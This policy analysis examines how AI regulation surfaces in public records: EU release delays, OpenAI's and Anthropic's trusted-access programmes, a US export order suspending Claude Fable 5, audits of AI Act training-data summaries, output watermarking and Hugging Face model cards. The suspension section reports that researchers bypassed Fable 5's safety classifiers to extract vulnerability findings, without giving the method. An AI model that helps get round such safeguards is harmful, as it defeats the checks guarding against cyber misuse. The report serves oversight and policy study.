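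Lists of missing products are much less reliable. A commentary in Fortune (2025) attributed late launches by Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, and the absence of OpenAI's video tool Sora from the EU and the UK, to Europe's laws. The AI Act does not apply in the UK, so it cannot directly explain Sora's absence there. Such lists also leave out products that arrived on time, which made up about nine in ten releases in GovAI's data.

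An open-weight model recorded as "withheld" from Europe may still be used there. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse connections from a region, but one that has published the weights elsewhere relies largely on the licence to keep Europeans from using them. A large European company will probably respect the licence, but a hobbyist may download the weights anyway.

### What the record can say about the AI Act

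The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release, but their data could hardly have shown such an effect. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the AI Office could not impose fines until August 2026, after the data end. The study therefore does not prove that the Act has been harmless.

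The numbers are also small. The four companies averaged about four releases a month over the eight years. At that pace, they would make 39 releases in ten months, and about four would reach the EU late if the overall rate held. They probably release models faster now, but even twice as many late releases would be too few to separate the Act's effect from the effect of one company changing its plans.

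The data offer slight evidence against the idea that companies held models back early for fear of the coming fines, since the researchers found no such case in the five months to May 2026. That could change now that the AI Office is using its powers. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later. Extending the dataset to the end of 2027 would be a simple way to test whether the gap between the EU and the UK widens again, since the Act applies only in the EU.

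John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should take delays into account when they design and apply AI rules. Delays are a drawback, but the study does not measure what Europeans received in return. Meta, for example, paused its use of their posts as training data, as the regulator had asked. Whether that was worth the wait depends on how much one values control over personal data.

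### How trusted access works

Trusted access means giving users different access to a model depending on who they are and what they intend to do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under Project Glasswing. It added partners from time to time and planned a broader scheme that cybersecurity organisations could apply to join.

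On 9 June Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for risky requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would flag some harmless questions, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, was the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned a biology programme that would lift the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep the cybersecurity ones.

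Anthropic went from limiting access to a handful of organisations to releasing a public version in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The change also reduced users' privacy, because Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it can investigate misuse.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access for cybersecurity work. By default, GPT-5.5 would refuse to write a working demonstration of a known software flaw, but it would write one for a vetted defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group, would also run the demonstration against a live test system. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable, so the levels differed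 chiefly in what OpenAI allowed the model to do.

The programme is now called Daybreak, and an applicant goes through roughly the following steps:

1. **Application.** An individual, company or government applies. A company's application must come from an administrator and describe its security work and how it would use the model.
2. **Checks.** OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Buying a subscription does not guarantee approval.
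3. **Activation.** Approval alone changes nothing. The organisation's owner or administrator must first switch access on for particular people or projects, and users may then have to turn it on for each request.
4. **Use.** The model refuses fewer security requests, but only for work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Customers may not resell the access or build it into products for other people.

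Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table shows what they unlocked in late November 2026 for three of OpenAI's models.

| | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical work** | Secure coding and patching | Analysing malware, responding to incidents | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, vulnerability research |
| **Open to individuals** | Yes | Yes, after checks | No, with rare exceptions |
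| **GPT-6 Sol** | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| **GPT-6 Cyber** | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals who disable the required account security or no longer have a suitable key may lose their approval and have to apply again, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. The guide also states that Daybreak is not available in every region, so access depends partly on location as well as trustworthiness.

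The biology programme works similarly but approves institutions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an authorised representative applies, verifies the organisation and describes the research. If OpenAI approves, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates access for named users. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. The Research tier gives access to the most capable biology models and requires a further review. Academic labs at American universities have a separate route, but approval for one lab does not cover other labs.

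The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reports that OpenAI restricted the model at launch to vetted business customers in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna. The restriction excluded all other countries, not just those in Europe, so European law is unlikely to explain it.

Release records can easily misclassify restricted-access programmes. GovAI's measure does not count a model as delayed in Europe if only a few American companies can use it, because the American public cannot use it either. GovAI therefore lists Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind separately. Without that list, Europe would appear to have had fully equal access in early 2026, even though a hospital in Lyon, for example, could not have used the strongest tool for finding flaws in its network.

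No AI law required these programmes, and the models' capabilities are enough to explain them. Law could still affect how the programmes develop. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes an optimistic scenario in which Anthropic's handling of Mythos becomes a norm and defenders get dangerous capabilities before attackers do. CEPS acknowledges that this depends on several assumptions, including that developers choose the right defenders. Outsiders cannot check that assumption because the companies do not publish how many applicants they reject, how long approval takes or what members achieve with their early access. Without this information, researchers cannot test the economic models of staged release on the programmes that most resemble them.

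### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gives its account of what followed in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and the later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

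At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. The directive took effect immediately and barred every foreign national from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

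On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On the same day, another developer released new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

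On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted routine programming work more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research.

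**1 July.** Fable 5 returned worldwide. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its remaining partners, including those abroad.

Mythos came back before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the government cared mostly about who was using the model. Anthropic knew the Mythos partners by name, and officials could approve them one at a time, but officials could not vet Fable's anonymous public users.

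Anthropic disputes that the weakness was serious. It tested eight other models, including weaker Anthropic models and a Chinese model, and found that all of them could produce the most worrying result in the Amazon report. It also says researchers at CAISI, the federal testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have only Anthropic's assessment of how much danger the order prevented.

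However, the episode is far stronger evidence than anything in the European record that a government action changed a release. For the European delays, GovAI's researchers had to infer companies' reasons from public statements. In this case, Anthropic withdrew the models within hours of the order and restored them the day after it ended, and it had no other reason to withdraw a product it had just launched.

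### The cost of not knowing who the users are

Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users, even though the order did not require the company to cut them off. Any developer that cannot separate its users under such an order must either shut out everyone or break the law, so developers have a strong incentive to gain that ability before another order arrives.

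To illustrate the size of the incentive with invented figures, suppose a model brings in $10 million a day and an order bars the customers who provide 60% of that for 18 days. A developer that must shut off everyone loses $180 million, while one that can keep serving the other customers loses $108 million. The ability to separate users would be worth up to $72 million in that episode. The losses would be smaller if customers switched to one of the developer's older models, as Anthropic's could.

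Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, argues that developers earn back their costs in the few months before competitors catch up, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the window lasts six months, an 18-day suspension uses up about a tenth of it.

Separating users by nationality is harder than separating them by location. A developer can usually estimate a user's location from an internet connection or billing address, but neither shows whether an engineer in Boston is French or American. To establish nationality, the developer would need identity documents or a guarantee from each customer's employer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that developers and their customers consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

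Trusted access programmes already have much of what developers would need to block a model for particular groups of users. OpenAI checks the identity of individual security researchers, and both companies know which organisations use their restricted models. If developers extended such checks to ordinary customers, a government could close a model to one group without affecting other users. Orders would then do less damage, but they might also become more common. Cutting off everybody provoked complaints from customers and experts at once. An order that quietly removed only foreigners would meet much less resistance in the country that issued it.

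This is still a prediction. Anthropic's published response focused on checking what people ask the model to do, using the new classifier, and none of its promises to the government involved checking nationality. OpenAI announced stricter account security for its most permissive cyber models in May, before the order, so that change cannot be a response to it. The evidence would be clearer if a developer began asking ordinary users for proof of nationality, or if it opened a model to verified Americans first and gave the order as its reason.

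### Whether an export order is a safety rule

The order worked much like a product recall. The government learned of a weakness in a safeguard, the model went off the market, and the company had to repair the safeguard before it could sell the model again. Seen that way, the order regulated safety more forcefully than any of the new state laws, none of which lets officials withdraw a model because a safeguard has failed. It also changed how Anthropic tests its models, since the company has promised the government earlier and wider access before release.

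Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department relied on two legal powers, one allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the other letting it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither power sets a standard for how safe a model must be. The firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

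The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators did not think it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

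Other companies can normally learn what to do from a safety rule, but this order went to one company in a private letter. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, although officials told Anthropic that a way around Fable's safeguards had prompted it. The department often sends such letters to chip exporters, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, but it had never sent one this broad. A developer that wanted to avoid a similar order could not look up which weaknesses the government would tolerate, and could only talk to officials before a launch, as the second developer did on 26 June.

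Just Security argues that the government may have had no better tool. An administration that does not want general safety regulation can only issue individual orders when it considers a model dangerous. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent statutory process, and has asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would probably hurt Anthropic less than being singled out, but they would also give its competitors and the public something to check.

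How one reads the release record depends on whether an export order counts as regulation. GovAI's researchers concluded that American national security concerns, "rather than regulation", may now be the greater barrier to European access. If an export order is regulation, their conclusion implies that the most important regulatory barrier of 2026 may have come from the US government. For tracing how government action changes releases, it seems more useful to count the order as regulation but keep it separate from the AI laws, because the order was a direct command and the laws work mainly through disclosure.

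### Was the motive political?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the order arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, seeking exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court, and senior officials publicly attacked the company.

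Some observers therefore saw the order as further punishment. The strongest evidence for this view is that the government took no action against other models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. Ball wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or an extreme form of national security caution. He found it hard to reconcile with the administration's willingness to sell advanced AI chips to China.

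Others thought Anthropic was to blame. The company had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, then sold the public a version whose safety depended on its safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its "product as a munition in every press release". On this view, the administration would have reacted badly to hearing that someone had got past those safeguards even if it had no grudge against Anthropic.

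Later events fit the punishment explanation less well. The government restored some access after two weeks and lifted the order four days later, once Anthropic had fixed the reported weakness. An administration that mainly wanted to hurt the company could have kept the models closed for longer. The other developer's restricted launch also suggests that officials had a wider concern about models with strong hacking abilities, although that company received a request rather than an order.

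Both motives could also have played a part, in that the government may have responded more harshly to a real security concern because of who had caused it. The government could do most to settle the question by publishing the directive and showing whether it had tested the same technique on competitors' models. The charge of favouritism would be much weaker if those tests had found that only Fable was dangerous, but hard to answer if the government had not looked at any other model before it acted.

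## Audits of training-data summaries and content marking

Release records show when and where people can use a model. To find out what its developer trained it on, outsiders have to rely on the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires.

### What the template covers

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a three-part form. In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model and gives the rough size of the training data. The second part covers where the data came from, and the third covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The answers must cover every stage of training, including later fine-tuning.

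How much a provider must disclose depends on the source of the data:

| Source | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for "large" datasets, a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of data (text, images and so on) | Who sold the licence and what it covers |
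| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Websites the provider crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages and all other domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on user data, and from which services | How much it used |
| Data generated by AI | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market | How much it used |

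The summaries are especially vague about the size of the data. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that the top box is already uninformative. SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, falls in the same box as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

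A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type used to train the model. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name any dataset above 300 billion tokens. But if it drew equally on 100 public datasets, it would not have to name any of them, because each would make up 1% of the total.

The list of domains is potentially the most useful part for publishers. A large company that scraped a million domains would have to list 100,000 of them. A small or medium-sized one would have to list only 1,000, because smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A national newspaper could probably find its domain on a large company's list, but a photographer with a personal website probably could not. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether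 they scraped an unlisted domain.

Providers do not have to list individual works or reveal what proportion of their data came from each source. The Commission reasons that the Act requires only a summary and that companies have trade secrets to protect. The think tank Open Future, which had proposed its own template, criticised the Commission in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures.

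Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, makes the more basic objection that even a complete list would show what a company used but not why. For example, outsiders do not know how Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's crawlers choose pages, and those choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English.

### From five summaries to eighty

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. They used search engines and AI search tools, and checked developers' websites, model repositories and technical papers by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them.

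Four of the five summaries came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish open project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The fifth was a Microsoft file for the Phi-4 model that resembled the template but lacked its title. In the field for whether the provider trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

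The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the search. Its August figures come from the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and its December figures come from the running list in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| | Summaries found | Judged missing | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
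| 12 January 2026 | 5 | No count | Unknown |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries doubled in four months, but coverage did not rise, because the number of models without one grew just as fast. The coverage percentages are much less certain than the counts of summaries, since nobody knows exactly how many summaries there should be.

The auditors counted a summary as "missing" if they could not find it, so some of the 46 may exist. The EU has no central register, and the lab found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summary pages more or less by accident. OpenAI's summaries were on a general help page about the AI Act.

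It is also unclear which models need their own summary. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, one document may cover several models if its contents would be the same for each. In August, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab accepted that this might be lawful if OpenAI had built Sol from Luna, but said it would count such models separately in future. That change alone could have raised the number of missing summaries in December. Fourteen of the 46 missing summaries are for Google models, and Google writes summaries for broad families of models. If those documents properly covered all fourteen, the share of summaries found in December would be 75%.

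Other problems make coverage look better than it is. The 80 summaries include a dozen for Microsoft models, such as Phi-2, that came out before August 2025 and do not need one until August 2027. Without them, the December share falls to 60%. The list of missing summaries is also incomplete. GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duty began, is on neither list. In August the lab named Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei among the Chinese companies without summaries, but its December list of missing summaries has no Chinese models.

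The audits show that filing went from rare to common between January and August, but they cannot establish whether coverage rose or fell slightly after that.

### How the auditors grade a summary

The auditors ask up to 242 questions about each summary, such as whether it names the crawlers and whether its links work. They score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiply the score by a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much they think the information matters. If a section had only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a summary that scored 1 on the first and 0 on the second would earn 96% of the points.

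Each summary receives a transparency grade for whether its information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade for whether its intended readers can find and understand that information. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* puts an A+ at 95% or more, a C+ at 60%, a C at 50% and a D+ at 40%.

The auditors assume a provider's answers are true unless something in the summary contradicts them. An A+ therefore means the provider filled in the form well, not that anyone checked the training data. The auditors chose the weights by judgement. One researcher verified the other's scores instead of scoring each document independently. The auditors treat optional fields as compulsory, to reward providers that disclose more than they must. A low grade may indicate a breach of the Act but does not prove one.

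Of the 64 summaries graded by early December, 46 received a C or C+ for transparency. The table gives examples from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. The table's last column shows the transparency score for the section on public datasets.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness | Public datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ | 100% |
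| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ | 100% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | D+ | 50% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | 6% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ | 36% |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ | 32% |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C | 7% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ | 54% |

Small open developers score highest partly because they have less to explain. A provider that did not crawl the web or train on user data can answer "no" in the relevant section and get full marks for transparency there. Apertus does this in four sections, which cover private, crawled, user and AI-generated data.

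This accounts for roughly a third of the gap. A simple average of the transparency scores in all eight sections gives Apertus 94% and GPT-5.5 71%. In the four sections where both developers had something to report, the averages are 88% and 73%, which narrows the gap from about 24 points to 16.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) scores the public-dataset section of OpenAI's training-data summary at 8% for usefulness. The only large public dataset that OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that grows through regular new snapshots. OpenAI does not say when the data was collected, so a publisher cannot look up whether its pages were in the version that OpenAI used.

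The clearest failure, which the lab found in August, was that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, even though the template explicitly requires it. Many answers were also too vague to act on. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, without saying whether it used them for the model in question.

### When the leading laboratories filed

For most of the first year, the leading developers gave about a paragraph on their data in each model's technical documentation. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduced these statements and found them largely the same as those for earlier models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the leading developers had still not published a summary.

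Providers filed their summaries as the date approached when the AI Office could start issuing fines. Sometime after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Maynard counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Maynard attributed most of the absences to the grace period for older models, but Fable 5 came out too late to qualify. By 7 August, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had published summaries too.

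The dates on individual documents fit the same pattern. GPT-5.5 was out by 24 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) updated its system card, a report on the model's safety tests. The summary the auditors assessed is dated 26 June, at least two months late. A later copy, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), is dated 29 July but still labelled version 1. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated a day after that, though GPT-5.2 is an older model. Anthropic was more punctual. It released Claude Opus 5 on 23 July, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) has the same date.

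This is some of the strongest evidence so far that an AI law changed what developers publish. The documents follow a form that only the EU requires, and the same companies had published nothing comparable a few months earlier. The evidence also suggests that the duty had little effect on the leading laboratories until fines became possible. They may have needed time, as the Commission published the template only nine days before the duty began. Google and OpenAI said in January that they were still working out what it required, although much smaller teams had already completed the template by then.

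Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that after August the Commission contacted developers that had not published the form and asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright law. In early August the auditors had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December they had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The Commission's requests are a plausible cause of these new summaries, but this is unproven because it has not named the companies it contacted.

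Enforcement has not yet made the summaries much more detailed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated a month after the AI Office gained its powers, scores 66% for transparency and 47% for usefulness, the same as the GPT-5.2 summary from July. Anthropic's scores rose slightly, from 57% and 48% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 60% and 49% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Why they disclose so little

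The reason companies give most openly is trade secrecy. xAI has challenged California's training-data law, which requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. Orr reports that a federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing. OpenAI and Anthropic filed under the law, but in general terms that left out details they consider competitively sensitive, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

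Orr thinks copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason to disclose little. A publisher that suspects a company of copying its articles needs evidence, and could start by checking an official list of scraped domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the auditors found nothing in Anthropic's summaries about which sites it had scraped. The companies have not offered this explanation themselves.

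Open Future suspects that the companies were waiting for somebody else to publish first. It also suggests that they did not want to make it obvious that they all train on much the same material, nearly everything publicly available on the web. If their training data is that similar, the trade-secret argument is weak for the list of domains, because competitors would learn little from it. The copyright explanation would remain just as strong, since the list could still be very useful to a publisher's lawyers.

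Bria AI is a small test of these explanations. It is a commercial company with secrets to protect, but it trains only on licensed data, so it has less reason to fear a copyright claim. Its summaries score B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. These scores fit the copyright explanation, but the template also requires little information about licensed data, which makes it easier for Bria to complete.

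### Marking what a model produces

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. Wilson Sonsini explains that companies can follow a voluntary code of practice endorsed by the Commission, or use other methods if they can show that these comply. People and businesses that publish deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose that the content is artificial.

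One of the two main ways providers mark a file is to attach signed metadata, a statement that records, for example, which company's system produced the file and when. The company signs the statement with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered it. C2PA is the best-known standard for this. Signed metadata can carry a lot of detail and is hard to forge, but it is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and some websites remove metadata when users upload a picture.

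A watermark consists of tiny changes that the generator makes to the pixels or sound, which people don't notice but a detector can find. It can survive a screenshot or moderate compression, but a determined person may be able to remove it. It usually carries much less information than metadata, and the detector gives a probability instead of a signed statement.

Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels to adjust. In a simple scheme, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text would contain about 50% favoured words and marked text perhaps 60%. A marked passage of 1,000 words would then have 600 favoured words instead of 500, a difference more than six times the normal random variation. A marked 20-word message would have 12 instead of 10, which could easily be chance. Paraphrasing also weakens the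 signal because it replaces favoured words.

OpenAI combines these methods. Its customer guide, *EU AI Act*, explains that the company's image and audio outputs carry C2PA metadata or SynthID watermarks, which anyone can check on a public website. A downstream developer that builds an app on OpenAI's models can therefore pass on marked images without extra work. For text, developers using OpenAI's programming interface must turn on watermarking themselves, and only organisations with an approved purpose can use the detector. OpenAI links access to the detector to its commitments under the EU's code of practice, so the law's influence is fairly clear in that case.

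The main audit of image generators predates the marking duty in Article 50. In a 2025 study, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used systems and found adequate watermarking in 19 (38%). Some providers were therefore marking images before the law required it, and a new audit would have to find adequate watermarking in considerably more than 38% of systems before anyone could credit Article 50 with a change. It should also test images after they have been screenshotted and uploaded to social media, since that is how most people will encounter them.

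For four months during the transition period, new systems had to mark their output while older ones did not. If the law caused developers to mark output, images from that autumn should carry marks more often when they came from systems launched after 2 August. That difference should have shrunk after 2 December, as the older systems caught up. Researchers could still test this if they saved original files during those months and recorded which system made each one.

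## Traces of regulation in open model sharing

Large companies filed most of the documents discussed so far. But people also build, modify and share models without asking permission, and much of this open experimentation happens on public platforms, where a student can upload an altered model in an afternoon. If these people had to work out their legal duties first, some might stop sharing. Public repositories are an obvious place to look for signs of this, although they contain only what people decided to publish.

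### Searching Hugging Face for the AI Act

Hugging Face, the largest of these platforms, hosts about three million public models, one million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces", which are mostly demonstration apps. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the platform for explicit references to the AI Act. The search covered about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages on which owners describe their work), one million discussions and the descriptions of 73 million commits, or saved changes. The researchers chose a cutoff of 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible, to give developers time to react.

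The researchers searched for the EU AI Act's name, the abbreviation "AIA" and the regulation's number, 2024/1689. This produced 3,332 matches, more than half of them useless. "AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands, and it matched garbled characters in other cards. After the researchers removed these matches and any non-English text, 1,567 records remained: 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits. About one card in 3,000 mentions the Act.

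Two coders labelled each match independently, then resolved their disagreements together. They had set most of the categories beforehand, but added one for owners who argued that the Act did not apply to them, and relabelled the earlier records. The coders' independent labels agreed in 96% of cases overall and 85% for discussions. The overall figure includes the false matches, many of which must have been easy to spot.

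| Category | Cards (1,394) | Discussions (41) | Commits (132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about compliance or responsibility | 81% | 39% | 48% |
| Material for understanding the Act | 10% | 17% | 26% |
| Tools for checking compliance | 8% | 7% | 27% |
| Claims that the Act does not apply | under 1% | none | none |
| Reports of alleged violations | under 1% | 37% | none |

The statements on model cards are typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners assert that their model complies. Others remind users in the EU that the Act covers what they do with the model, or warn that it may count as high-risk. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that owners mostly state who is responsible for complying and seldom explain how anyone complies. Such a statement takes almost no effort to write and contains nothing that outsiders can check. Telling downstream developers that they are legally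 responsible does little to help them learn how a model performs.

Nine cards contain claims that the Act does not apply. One owner reasoned that the model was not general-purpose because its training took fewer than 10^23 operations. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines and is not in the Act's definition. The owner may well be right that the model is not general-purpose, but such a model can still fall under other parts of the Act, such as the duty to mark generated content.

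Fifteen of the 41 discussions reported alleged violations, but one user started ten of them, so the count is weak evidence that the community polices itself. Other users reported that person as spam in three of those ten. Four of the remaining five concerned licences or copyright.

One discussion records a developer withdrawing support for models partly because of the Act. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two versions of an image generator from 2022, announced that it had deprecated both to tidy up its range and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" in 2026. It did not name the requirements, though the duty to mark generated images is a likely candidate. The Act may have sped up their retirement, but newer versions had already replaced both models, so experimenters probably lost little.

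### Why silence is hard to interpret

One card in 3,000 mentions the Act, but this is not a compliance rate. More than half of the cards describe datasets and Spaces, and many of the models are too small or specialised to count as general-purpose. If, for example, only 5,000 of the two million model cards belonged to models with duties under the Act, the 1,012 model cards that mention it would be equivalent to a fifth of that group, rather than a twentieth of one percent of all model cards. The study does not establish how many models have such duties.

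Some owners may be relying on the Act's partial exemption for open-source models, though many may not have the kind of licence it requires. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Stalnaker and colleagues that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. Adding this declaration takes a minute, so if the exemption influenced ordinary developers, the share should have risen since August 2025, which would be easy to measure.

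Other owners may never have heard of the Act, or may comply without naming it. The search covered cards but not other files or company websites, so it would miss a training-data summary published separately. Several small open developers have written summaries that earned top grades from auditors, so documentation can be good even when few cards mention the Act. The search also excluded gated repositories, which people can open only after accepting the owner's terms, and some owners might have added these gates because of the Act.

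The number of mentions could also overstate how many people have thought about the law. The researchers did not check how many cards came from the same owner or from automated accounts. The regulation's formal number appears in 470 model cards, which may be a sign of copied templates.

The most serious gap in this evidence is that it leaves out models that were never uploaded. A student who reads about fines and keeps a model on a laptop leaves no model card, discussion or commit. A rule that deterred many people from sharing models could therefore leave as few traces as a rule that nobody noticed.

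Mojica-Hanke and colleagues nevertheless call for immediate action, asking Hugging Face to provide templates and an automatic check that tells model owners when they need to document compliance, much as the software platform GitHub warns programmers about insecure components. This would probably help small developers, who currently have to interpret the Act themselves. But the evidence doesn't support such a strong recommendation because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model may comply with the Act even if its card doesn't mention it.

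### Counts that would show a slowdown

Counts of new models by region, before and after August 2025, would be much more informative than mentions. Suppose developers in the EU published 1,000 general-purpose models in the year before the duties began and 1,300 in the year after, while developers elsewhere went from 10,000 to 15,000. At the same rate of growth, the EU would have reached 1,500, about 200 more than it did. This difference might understate the effect, because the Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU and could have discouraged some developers elsewhere too.

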